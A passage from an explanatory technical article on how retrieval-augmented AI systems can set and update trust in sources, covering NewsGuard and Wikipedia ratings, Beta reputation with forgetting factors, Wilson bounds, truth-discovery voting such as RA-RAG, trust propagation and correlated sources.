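| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

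Readers can easily mistake the total for the percentage of a site's claims that are true. A site that fails the first two criteria, which are the most important, and passes the rest scores 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". A careful site that publishes anonymously and fails all four disclosure criteria at the bottom of the table scores 75, or "Generally Credible". The 15-point gap greatly understates how much more a system should believe the second site's claims. A system that uses these ratings would do better to consider the first two criteria separately from the total.

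The pass-or-fail rule also makes the score slow to change. If a source's reliability falls from 95% to 80%, its score stays the same unless the editors decide that it now fails one of the criteria. The score also covers the whole site. Microsoft, which shows the ratings to students in one of its education tools, warns that a newspaper with a perfect score still publishes opinion pieces. When the Icelandic reviewers assessed pages from Vísir, a mainstream news portal, every page they flagged as untrustworthy was an opinion piece sent in by a member of the public, according to Einarsson and colleagues.

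How soon a rating reflects a change at a site depends on whether somebody notices the change. NewsGuard aims to review every site at least once a year. In 2019, when the company rated far fewer sites, the interval was three months, according to News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work?* (2019). NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings* lists events that lead to an immediate review, including a new owner, a high-profile error and a move to a new domain. An analyst then reassesses the site and asks it for comment on any likely failure, and a senior editor and both chief executives review the result.

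A gradual decline may set off none of these alarms. It would then go undetected until the yearly review, which would be six months away on average and up to a year away at worst. In six months, an assistant that takes ten claims a day from the source would take about 1,820. At 80% reliability, 364 of them would be false, compared with 91 at the old 95%.

Ratings can also be too harsh. NewsGuard originally gave the website of the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, a failing grade. After a new review it raised the rating and wrote, as Nieman Lab reported, "We made a mistake". A system that had copied the first rating would have underrated the site until it fetched the second. Publishers can also influence their ratings, and by NewsGuard's count nearly a quarter of rated sites have changed something to get a higher score. Readers benefit when a site starts correcting its errors, but adding a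 page about its owners also earns points and doesn't make the articles more accurate.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of grades for "perennial sources", the outlets that come up repeatedly in discussions about what articles may cite. The main grades run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should generally avoid the source. Changing a grade takes a new discussion, which nobody is required to start, and a formal one usually runs for about a month. The list marks an entry as stale after four years without discussion. It is especially useful to a retrieval system because editors can grade a source separately by date and subject. For example, they gave CNET separate grades for the years before its sale in 2020 and for the period when it published AI-written articles. A system can use these dates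 to keep the old claims and recheck only the later ones.

On May 12, 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, now shows its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. OpenAI and Google have not built the scores into their products. A subscriber who gets an answer based on TASS, the Russian state news agency, sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning. The score appears after the chatbot has written the answer, so it can change how much the reader believes the answer but not how the model weighed its sources.

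NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem of chatbots repeating false claims. It reported in May that leading chatbots did so on controversial news topics 29% of the time, and in June, when it launched its own chatbot, it put the figure at 35%. In August its researchers worked with the American broadcaster NPR to write 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", although some of the AI summaries in search engines called for more caution. These results don't contradict each other, because the questions differed, but the choice of questions clearly has a large effect on the results.

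The main public criticism of NewsGuard's ratings is political. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, considers them biased against conservative publications, according to NewsGuard's complaint in its lawsuit against the agency (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard responds in the complaint that its criteria are non-partisan and fully disclosed. The FTC demanded its rating records in May 2025 and dropped the investigation in April 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), after three large advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using such ratings to decide where to buy ads. NewsGuard also has critics on the left. Consortium News sued over its low rating and lost in March 2025. According to NewsGuard, the judge ruled that the site had not adequately alleged that the government controlled NewsGuard's decisions.

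None of these disputes settled whether the ratings are accurate. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of claims from sites across the political spectrum and see whether sites with the same score are right equally often. A system with a verification agent collects this kind of evidence anyway and could use it to correct the ratings it borrowed.

### Approved lists

An approved list turns each source's rating into a yes or no. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot that answers only from the 12,000 sources the company considers reliable, about a third of the more than 36,000 it has rated.

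In the Icelandic study, such a restriction nearly halved how often the service answered the question. Besides the open web search described earlier, Einarsson and colleagues had the service answer the same 287 questions from a closed collection of about 670 expert-written articles. The reviewers judged that it answered the question 48.5% of the time using the closed collection, against 91.5% using the open web. Of the 179 questions they reviewed in both versions, the service answered 82 only when it used the web and 8 only when it used the collection.

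In 87% of the collection's failures, the model wrote that the material didn't contain enough information. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers found 87% of those from the collection fit to publish after minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. The difference in factual accuracy (89% against 85%) was small enough to be chance. The comparison somewhat favours the collection, because the questions it could answer were probably those that experts had already covered well.

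The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and nobody had updated them since. Reviewers flagged an outdated source in 6% of the answers. This figure isn't comparable with the 35% for the web, because reviewers could flag these articles only for age. An approved list therefore needs expiry dates, like any other stored information.

Another result from the study supports fixing the sources in advance. The web version cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in none of its 287 answers. In another run a few days apart, the researchers gave the same model the same questions with a slightly different output format, and it cited RÚV 50 times. Without a fixed list, the choice of sources can depend on technical details that nobody thought of as editorial decisions.

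Einarsson and colleagues are nevertheless wary of approved lists, because whoever keeps the list gains editorial power, which is awkward for a public body answering questions before a referendum. They suggest showing readers where the information came from, having independent experts label sources, or letting users limit the search. For their own service, they propose adding the expert articles to the web search, so the model can use them where they exist and look elsewhere for the rest. This keeps most of the coverage but brings back the problem of how much weight to give each web page.

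### Weights set by hand

One way to set initial trust is to multiply each page's similarity score by a fixed weight for its source type, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did in the reranking test described earlier. In addition to the weights already mentioned, they gave government sources 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organisations 0.70, user posts 0.40 and unknown sources 0.35. The share of deliberately misleading documents in the top five fell on four of the ten questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two.

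The two failures were a question on cancer screening and one on whether treatments work. In both, the number of misleading documents in the top five rose from one to two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the weights pushed honest documents from low-rated sources below misleading ones. For example, without weights, an honest page from an unknown source with a similarity of 0.80 ranks above a misleading user post with a similarity of 0.72. With weights, the page scores 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.280 and the post scores 0.72 × 0.40 = 0.288, so the post ranks higher.

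The gap between high and low weights also affected retrieval. On four of the questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five was 0.50 with no weights. It rose to 0.55 when the highest and lowest weights were 0.25 apart, and to 0.80 when they were 0.65 apart. A wider gap of 0.89 brought no further gain. Four questions are too few to show which gap is best, but the results are a reason to try several.

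A system that treats a ranking weight as a probability will make errors. Suppose it put the 0.35 weight for unknown sources into the background section's formula for yes/no claims. The multiplier would be 0.35/0.65 = 0.54, so confirmation from an unknown source would lower a claim from even odds to 35%. Some sources are wrong more often than right, but the fact that a source is unknown is no evidence that it is one of them.

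### A neutral start

In the same formula, the strictly neutral starting value for a new source is 50%. This makes the multiplier 0.5/0.5 = 1, so a report from the source changes nothing until the system has checked some of its claims. This is safe but wastes information, because most new sources are probably right more than half the time. A less strict version starts a new source at the average accuracy of similar sources the system has already checked. If new websites on a subject have been right 70% of the time, a report from the next one multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, which takes a claim from 50% to 70%.

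Starting every source at a neutral level of trust gives a small specialist journal or a new local newspaper a chance it wouldn't get if the system relied on the model's leanings or most lists, but it gives a fake copy of an online shop the same chance. A source with a bad record can even gain by returning under a new name, unless somebody connects the two, as NewsGuard tries to do when a site changes domains. So the neutral level should stay well below the trust a good source can earn, and the system should check a new source's early claims more often than those of an established one.

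Even if a system starts out neutral, its model can favor some sources without anyone noticing. Song and colleagues found that two invented shops get equal treatment. But the model judges a familiar name by its reputation, even if the system's records give it no credit. In the same tests, hiding names and web addresses from the model weakened its preferences but did not remove them. Hiding this information also stops the model from using helpful knowledge, such as which journals are strong in medicine. A designer can have one part of the system compare the claims without names and another apply the recorded trust afterwards.

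The designer also has to decide how many checked claims the starting level should count as. Suppose a system starts a well-rated source at 90%, but only 30 of the first 50 claims it checks are true. If the starting level counts as 100 checked claims, of which 90 were true, the estimate after those 50 is (90 + 30)/(100 + 50) = 80%. If it counts as 10, the estimate is (9 + 30)/(10 + 50) = 65%, much closer to the 60% found by checking. The starting level should count as the smaller number of claims when it comes from a rating that may be a year old or a leaning that a model picked up in training.

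## Scoring a source from its record

As a system checks more of a source's claims, its trust depends more on the source's record than on the starting level. If the system can find out which claims were true, it can count the right and wrong ones. A verification agent can do this for tax rates by comparing them with the official schedule. For this morning's news, the system often has no way to find out what is true and can only compare the sources with one another.

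### From counts to an estimate

Suppose an agent has found r of a source's claims true and s of them false. The simplest estimate of the source's reliability, r/(r + s), gives 100% to a source whose only checked claim was true. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) avoids this problem with a standard result from statistics. Jøsang and Ismail wanted to rate traders in online commerce, and designers now use the same method to score AI agents and tools.

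Start by treating every reliability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the reliability is p, the chance of a particular sequence of r true and s false claims is

p^r × (1 − p)^s

By Bayes' rule, each value of p is then plausible in proportion to this quantity. Statisticians call the resulting curve a Beta distribution, and its average is

estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula in effect adds two imaginary claims to the record, one true and one false. A source with no record gets 1/2, a source with one true claim gets 2/3, and a source with seven true claims and one false one gets 8/10. The source in the running example, with 190 true claims out of 200, gets 191/202, or 94.6%. A designer can set a different starting level by changing the number of true and false imaginary claims, as in the previous section's example of 90 true out of 100.

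The width of the curve also matters. A source with no record and a source that was right in 50 of 100 claims both get 50%, but ten more true claims would raise the first to 92% and the second only to 54%. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) makes the same point about researchers and concludes that a reputation needs two numbers, a value and an uncertainty.

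### Letting old evidence fade

The Beta estimate assumes that the source never changes, which is why ElSalamouny (2009) calls it a static model. In the running example, the source's reliability has dropped to 80%. Suppose the agent checks 40 more claims and finds 32 true. The record is now 222 true claims out of 240, which is still 92.5% (or 92.1% with the two imaginary claims). At this rate, the agent would have to check 400 new claims before the share fell to 85%, and even more if the old record were longer or better.

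Jøsang and Ismail's solution is a forgetting factor, written λ (lambda), which is a number below 1. Before the agent adds a new result, it multiplies both counts by λ:

r ← λ × r, plus 1 if the new claim is true

s ← λ × s, plus 1 if the new claim is false

The agent has to store only these two numbers, not the full history. With λ = 0.97, a result loses half its weight after 23 further claims, and the total weight levels off at 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33 claims. After the 40 new claims, the 200 old ones have a combined weight of 9.8 and the new ones 23.5, so the estimate is

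(9.8 × 0.95 + 23.5 × 0.80) / 33.3 = 84.4%

Forgetting makes the estimate noisier because it rests on fewer claims. The last column of the table gives the standard error for a source that stays 95% reliable. The standard error is the typical gap between the estimate and the true reliability due to chance.

| Forgetting factor | Estimate after 40 claims at 80% | New claims needed to reach 85% | Standard error |
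|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 92.5% | 400 | 1.5 points |
| 0.99 | 89.5% | 100 | 1.8 points |
| 0.97 | 84.4% | 36 | 2.7 points |
| 0.90 | 80.2% | 10 | 5.0 points |

With a factor of 0.90, the score reaches a source's new level almost at once, but a single false claim lowers it from 95% to 85.5%. A system that used this factor would regularly lose trust in good sources because of chance errors. With 0.97, one false claim lowers the score by about 3 points. The best factor depends on how often sources change and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

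Fast forgetting also keeps estimates away from the extremes, as Jøsang and Ismail found. The two imaginary claims don't fade, so they count for more as the real record shrinks. A source that is never wrong can reach at most 97.2% with a factor of 0.97, and 91.7% with a factor of 0.90. Including the imaginary claims in the calculation above lowers the 84.4% to 82.5%.

Some systems use a moving average, which does nearly the same thing. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for scoring language models that debate one another, gives the latest result a weight of 0.15 and the old score 0.85. Over a long record, this is equivalent to a forgetting factor of 0.85. For a source that is right 95% of the time, the score's standard error would be about 6 percentage points.

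Evidence can also lose weight as time passes. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools and data sources they use and look up one another's ratings. A rating in Cairn loses half its weight every three days, so the estimate is noisier when new results arrive slowly. An agent that checked ten claims a day from one source would have the equivalent of 44 claims on record, and a standard error of 2.3 percentage points for a source that is right 95% of the time. If it checked one claim a day, it would have the equivalent of five claims and a standard error of 7.4 points.

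A half-life of three days may suit a web service that can break overnight, but it would erase a quarterly journal's record between issues. *Manipulation-resistant reputation* recommends matching the rate of decay to the material. It puts the half-life of a post on X at minutes, a blog post at months, and scientific literature at years.

### Thin records

When a mistake would be costly, the system may want to know how bad the source could plausibly be. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use the Wilson lower bound for such decisions. It is the low end of a 95% confidence interval for the source's reliability. With n checked claims, of which a share p were true, the bound is

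[p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The z² terms keep the bound sensible for very short records. The table compares it with the plain share and the Beta estimate.

| Record | Plain share | Beta estimate | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 true | 100% | 75% | 34% |
| 19 of 20 true | 95% | 91% | 76% |
| 190 of 200 true | 95% | 95% | 91% |

The source with two correct claims out of two ranks first by share of correct claims but last by the Wilson bound, well behind the source that was right 190 times out of 200.

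The bound works as a threshold, for example when a system acts on a source's medical claims only if the bound is above 85%. But it does not work as the reliability in the background section's formula for updating odds, where the Beta estimate is the better choice. A source that had been right both times would have a bound of 34%, and like the 0.35 ranking weight in the previous section, that value would turn the source's report into evidence against the claim.

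The Wilson bound offers little protection against a change in the source, because it adjusts for a small number of claims but gives equal weight to old and new ones. After the 40 claims at 80%, the plain record of 222 out of 240 still has a lower bound of 88%, well above the source's current accuracy.

Cairn deals with thin records by moving the estimate towards 50%. If n is the total weight of the ratings after fading, the score is

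score = c × estimate + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n/(n + 3)

A single rating of zero lowers a new tool's Beta estimate to 1/3, but c, Cairn's measure of confidence, is only 1/4, so the score falls only to 0.458. One hostile or mistaken rating therefore does little damage. Cairn also reports c next to the score so that an agent can distinguish a tool nobody has rated from one with mixed reviews.

### Sources nobody has checked lately

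If a system hasn't checked a source for months, it has less reason to believe the old score. Jlassi and colleagues let trust drift back towards 50% with a half-life of 30 days:

trust now = 0.5 + (last trust − 0.5) × 0.5^(days/30)

A source at 95% would fall to 72.5% after 30 days without a check and to 61% after 60 days. Its reports would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 19 at first, but only by 2.6 after 30 days. This is harsh on reliable sources that publish rarely. A national statistics office that a system consults once a year would have to earn the system's trust again every time. A gentler rule would move trust towards the average for similar sources, such as the 70% for new websites in the earlier example, and would use a longer half-life for sources that publish rarely.

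Drift also raises trust in bad sources. A trust score of 20% would rise to 35% after a month, even if the source had not improved. This can be useful, because the source gets tried again. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly, and Cairn caught 95% of them within the simulated period. Once caught, an agent received few requests, so its bad ratings faded. Other agents then went back to it, and their new ratings exposed it again. A change from always right to always wrong is much easier to notice than a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80%.

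The same simulations tested a strict cutoff, under which the system refuses to use low-rated agents at all. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system catches most of the bad agents and wrongly flags few good ones. The F1 score for catching liars was 1.00 when agents chose their partners at random, and 0.94 when they favoured well-rated partners without excluding the others. With the strict cutoff it was 0.07, because the liars received too few requests for their records to show that they were lying.

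### Separate scores for separate subjects

Jlassi and colleagues score each agent separately in each subject. An agent with an excellent record in programming still starts at 50% when it first makes a medical claim. This prevents it from building a reputation on easy questions in one subject and using it on hard questions in another.

Scoring each subject separately makes each record shorter. If the 200 claims in the running example covered ten subjects evenly, each subject would have 20 claims, and the Wilson bound for 19 out of 20 is 76%, compared with 91% for the full record. A compromise is to start each new subject from the source's overall record but count that record as only a few claims, so that a handful of checks in the new subject can outweigh it.

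Jlassi and colleagues' system uses the trust score to help settle conflicts between AI agents that write to a shared memory. When two agents give different values for the same fact, the system averages three numbers for each value: how recent the claim is, how good its evidence is and the agent's trust score. If the two averages differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both values and leaves the conflict open.

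They tested this on 3,456 artificial cases. The usual rule, in which the latest entry wins, decided 97% of the cases and chose a wrong value over an available right one in 23% of its decisions. The three-part score decided only 58% of the cases but made this mistake in 13% of its decisions. With trust fixed at 50% for every agent, the system decided 33% of the cases and made the mistake in 16% of its decisions, so using track records improved both figures. On two sets of real data, the share of correct decisions rose too little to rule out chance. One of these tests also held trust at 50% throughout, so it can't show what a track record adds.

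### Why a running total is slow to turn

Some systems add up points instead of estimating a percentage. A team at the University of Notre Dame built a RAG system that draws on documents held by many independent owners, and Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, explain how it scores them. Every source starts with 10 points. After each answer, the system works out how much each document influenced the text, and calls this f. It then updates the score R of the source that supplied the document:

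R ← R + f if the answer was correct

R ← R − f if the answer was wrong

The system stores the scores on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can alter. This prevents an administrator from secretly favouring a source, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

To choose documents for the next answer, the system combines the scores with the match between document and question:

final score = (1 − α) × match + α × scaled R

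The scaling gives the source with the most points a 1 and the source with the fewest a 0. Suppose α is 0.5, the best source has a document with a match of 0.5, and the worst source has one with a match of 0.9. The best source's document scores 0.75 and the worst source's scores 0.45. If α is 0.2 instead, they score 0.60 and 0.72, so the order reverses. The scaled values also don't reflect how far apart the sources are. If the best source has 10.1 points and the worst has 10.0, they still get 1 and 0.

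Lu and colleagues tested the system on six simulated sources, with between 0% and 100% of each source's documents corrupted. In one version, every source held the same documents, and the researchers replaced some of the correct words with random ones. After 500 practice questions, the system answered 42.7% of questions correctly with a small language model, compared with 30.6% for ordinary retrieval from the same corrupted documents. With a larger model, it answered 46.6% correctly, compared with 37.4%. The 10.7% improvement the researchers report matches the average of these two gains (12.1 and 9.2 percentage points). The cleanest source supplied about 40% of the documents used in the first hundred questions and more than 80% later.

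In the other version each source held different documents, as real sources do, and the gains were only 1.9 and 3.0 points. The most reliable source often lacked the answer, and its high score pushed irrelevant documents up the list.

The sources in these tests never changed, so the tests couldn't reveal the main weakness of a running total, which is that it can keep rising after a source gets worse. In the running example, if every document has an influence of 1, the source has 10 + 190 − 10 = 190 points after 190 right claims and 10 wrong ones. If its reliability then drops to 80%, each new claim still adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, and after 40 more claims the total is about 214. The total will keep rising as long as the source is right more than half the time. Even if reliability fell to 40% instead, the source would lose only 0.2 points per claim on average and would take 900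 claims to fall from 190 points to its starting score of 10.

A total also favors sources that make more claims. A source that was right in 600 of 1,000 claims would have 210 points, more than the one that was right in 190 of 200. Dividing the total by the number of claims would correct this. A forgetting factor would make the score respond to change. With a factor of 0.97, the score in the example would level off at 30 points and fall to about 23 after the 40 claims at 80%.

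### Scoring without an answer key

For many claims, no one has worked out the truth in advance. Researchers in truth discovery have studied this problem since the 2000s. TruthFinder, an early method from 2008, dealt with websites that gave conflicting facts. One online bookshop, for example, listed a single author for *Rapid Contextual Design*, while another listed three. Such methods assume that a source is probably reliable if its facts are true, and that a fact is probably true if reliable sources state it. Because each judgment depends on the other, the computer starts with a guess about the sources, uses it to judge the facts, uses the facts to judge the sources again, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

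At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", to estimate the accuracy of 119 million pages. In their model, a source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and each of n false values with probability (1 − A)/n. Every source starts at A = 0.8. The computer estimates the probability that each fact is true, then updates each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states.

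Search engines traditionally judged sites by signals such as links, which mostly measure popularity. Dong and colleagues point out that gossip sites often scored well on links without being reliable. Chard and colleagues found a similar gap on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They had a language model grade three comments from each of 5,000 agents, and the grades had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes (0.03) or karma points (0.02).

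Dong and colleagues also had to account for mistakes by their own software, which were far more common than mistakes on the pages. In one of their examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs read the pages, some of them badly, and together returned each answer 12 times. A method that attributed every wrong reading to the pages would have rated accurate pages as unreliable. Their model therefore estimates the accuracy of the programs and the pages separately.

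Scores from a verification agent need the same correction, because the agent's errors make good sources look less reliable than they are. If the agent correctly judges 95% of true claims and 95% of false claims, a source that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. A designer who knows the agent's error rate can work backwards from 90.5% to the true figure.

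### Weighted votes in RA-RAG

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to RAG. Its system, reliability-aware RAG (RA-RAG), scores sources before it answers any users. It needs questions that the sources' documents can answer, but it doesn't need the correct answers.

The system first searches each source separately and has a language model answer every question from that source's documents alone. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "November 2018" and "11/2018" count as one. At the start every source has a weight of 1, and for each question the answer with the highest total weight wins. Next, the system calculates w for each source, which is the share of its answers that agreed with the winners. Questions that the source couldn't answer don't count. The source's new weight is

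v = N × w − 1

where N is the number of different answers that could come up. The system votes again with the new weights, recalculates w, and continues until the weights settle.

A source that guesses at random among N answers is right 1/N of the time, so its weight is zero. With four possible answers, the weight is 4w − 1, where w is the source's accuracy. A source with w = 0.9 gets 2.6, and three sources with w = 0.4 get 0.6 each, or 1.8 together. If the three agree on one answer and the strong source gives another, the strong source's answer wins, although it would lose a plain vote three to one. Dong and colleagues' probability model also favours the strong source's answer over the other, by odds of 27 to 8, provided the three weaker sources made their errors independently.

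RA-RAG also has to check that an answer came from the source. When Hwang and colleagues gave a model irrelevant documents with trivia questions, it still answered 26% of the questions correctly from its training. Without a correction, the source would get credit for those answers. A filter that compares each answer with the documents reduced the share to 4%. In a test with one good source and four bad ones that covered few of the questions, the filter raised the accuracy of the final answers from 49.0% to 53.7%.

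The main tests date from 2024 and 2025 and used small language models of the time. The hardest used nine sources, with good ones right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. When seven of the nine were bad, RA-RAG answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.7% for a plain vote, and did as well as a version that was given each source's true reliability. When only one was bad, RA-RAG and the plain vote were about equal (73.7% and 74.0%).

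Two good sources could prevail against seven bad ones because the bad ones rarely agreed with each other. For each question, the researchers had prepared nine wrong answers, and a bad source picked one at random. Each source also covered only 60% of the questions. On average, the correct answer got about 1.5 votes per question, and each wrong answer got about 0.4.

Hwang and colleagues also tried real sources, using Google News to check the claims of two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. The table compares their estimates with the share of claims that fact-checkers found true.

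| Source | Estimated reliability | Share found true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| X account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are in the right order, but two of them are 7 to 8 points too low. The system did worst at judging individual posts from the X account (80% correct, compared with 93% and 95% for the politicians' claims), because there was less coverage of recent posts to compare them with. The politicians' figures cover only claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact chose to check, so they are a poor measure of how often either politician is right in general.

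RA-RAG calculates its weights in advance, so they don't reflect a change in a source until the next update. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable account could be hacked and post many false claims before then. Scoring 1,000 sources took nearly 15 hours on one graphics processor, so a large system can't easily repeat the process every hour. Answering questions takes much less computation, because the system starts with the most reliable source and works down the list only until four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, it consulted fewer than nine per question on average, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

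### Spreading a few judgements over many documents

A system often has a small amount of reliable feedback, for instance from users who report wrong answers, but far too little to cover every document. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, spread this feedback to documents that nobody has judged. Their system, TrustPropRAG, appeared in September 2026. It builds a graph, which here means a network, and links two documents if they support each other, contradict each other or come from the same source. It then gives every document a trust score t between 0 and 1 that makes the following total as small as possible:

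- for each pair that agrees or shares a source, (t₁ − t₂)², which pulls the two scores together
- for each pair that contradicts, (t₁ + t₂ − 1)², which makes one score fall as the other rises
- for each document with feedback, (t − y)², where y is close to 1 for a good document and close to 0 for a bad one

The system also weights each link by how confident it is that the relation is real.

Suppose document A contradicts document B, and B agrees with document C. If a user confirms A, so that its y is 1, the best scores are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Without that confirmation, scores of 0 for A and 1 for B and C would fit just as well. In any such network, replacing every score t with 1 − t leaves the first two parts of the total unchanged. Agreement and contradiction can therefore sort documents into groups, but only outside feedback can show which group is right.

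When feedback conflicts, the scores settle between good and bad. If three documents form a chain in which each agrees with the next, and users mark the first as good and the last as bad, the scores are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. Li and Chen proved a limit on how much feedback on one document can change another document's score, and the limit shrinks with every link between the two documents.

They tested TrustPropRAG on three sets of 300 questions. For half the questions, they added fluent documents that supported a wrong answer, and they simulated feedback on 30% of all documents. TrustPropRAG's share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the strongest rival method in each setting. The table shows how much of the effect came from spreading the feedback, averaged over two of the question sets.

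| Method | Correct answers | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31% | 51% |
| Feedback used only on the documents judged | 36% | 62% |
| Feedback spread through agreement and contradiction | 44% | 79% |
| The same, plus links between documents from one source | 49% | 92% |

The last row probably overstates how well the method works. These two sets of questions had no information about sources, so Li and Chen simulated it in a way that never assigned factual and false documents to the same source. The source links therefore indicate almost perfectly which documents are factual. The third row better indicates what to expect from real sources, although the false documents were still artificial.

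TrustPropRAG needs little feedback. Most of the improvement came from judgements on the first 10% of documents. Even when 40% of the feedback was wrong, the system did better than with no feedback.

When a source goes bad, however, the links between its documents can delay the loss of trust. Suppose users mark one of its old articles as good and a new one as bad, and the two are linked only by their common source. The best scores are then 2/3 for the old article and 1/3 for the new one, because the link lowers the old article's score and raises the new one's. Linking only documents from the same period would reduce this effect.

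### When agreement and influence mislead

Methods that learn from agreement can fail completely if most sources share the same error. Suppose RA-RAG's voting rule is used with five sources (N = 5), where three always give the same false answers and the other two are always right. In the first round, the false answer wins every vote by three to two, so the bad sources always agree with the winner and the good ones never do. The new weights are 4 for each bad source and −1 for each good one, which makes the next vote 12 to −2. Further rounds leave the weights unchanged, so the system keeps choosing the false answers by the same margin.

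Chard and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Cairn's ratings. They simulated agents that gave every other agent a rating of zero, regardless of performance. While these agents were a minority, they did almost no harm. As their number approached that of the honest agents, the system began to flag nearly all the honest ones as bad. The change was sudden, so a system may work well with 40% dishonest raters and show no sign that it would fail at 50%.

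Sources can share an error without colluding, for example when several websites copy the same wrong article, as the next section discusses. The best protection is to check some claims independently. Dong and colleagues suggest setting the sources' starting values from an authoritative database, so that the process begins by favoring the good sources. In the example with five sources, the good ones would win the first vote if they started with a weight of 2 and the others with 1.

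Another error is to reward a source for influencing the answer, whether or not the source was right. Lu and colleagues' system gives a sentence an influence score, f, by comparing the model's answers with and without it. In one of their examples, the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The sentence that names Wilhelm Röntgen scores 0.36, and two other sentences about the prize score 0. A false sentence that named someone else could get the same score as the Röntgen sentence by changing the answer just as much.

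A source's score depends on the truth only through somebody's judgement of the final answer. In the experiments the researchers knew the correct answers, but in practice the judgement may come from users who asked because they didn't know. If they accept a convincing false answer, the source that supplied it gains points, and the more it influenced the answer, the more points it gains.

Language models may make this worse by giving influence to the wrong sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how far models change their estimates when a named source gives them a new figure. The models changed their estimates more for popular sources than for unpopular ones, but no more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Larger and newer models were better at recognising true claims, but not at recognising reliable sources. A score based on influence would therefore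 tend to favour popular sources, and the system would then retrieve them more often. Asking the models to assess a source's reliability before changing their estimates improved their judgement, which is a reason to keep that assessment separate from writing the answer.

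## Allowing for sources that copy one another or the AI

Suppose an assistant finds five pages that confirm the same yes/no claim, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. By the background section's formula, each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so five of them raise the odds from even to 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If four of the pages copied the first, the claim is only 80% likely to be true. An assistant that treats the copies as independent calculates an error rate of about one in a thousand for such claims, but the actual rate is one in five.

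Many sources fall between these extremes. Two newspapers may work from the same press release, for example, but each make a few phone calls of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for how many independent sources k partly dependent ones are worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the sources' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The table applies the formula to the five pages by raising the multiplier of 4 to the effective number instead of the fifth power.

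| Correlation between errors | Five pages count as | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |

The formula is exact for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve, but for yes/no claims it is an approximation that slightly overestimates the equivalent number of independent reports. For three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 1.88, while Shao and colleagues' exact calculation, for reports that are right 65% of the time, gives 1.70. The formula's result can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand pages count for less than two independent ones.

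### How often sources copy, and how models react

Copying is routine in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share must be higher, because many articles' copies were outside the sample. Of 150 matched pairs examined, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices. False stories can spread by the same routes. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

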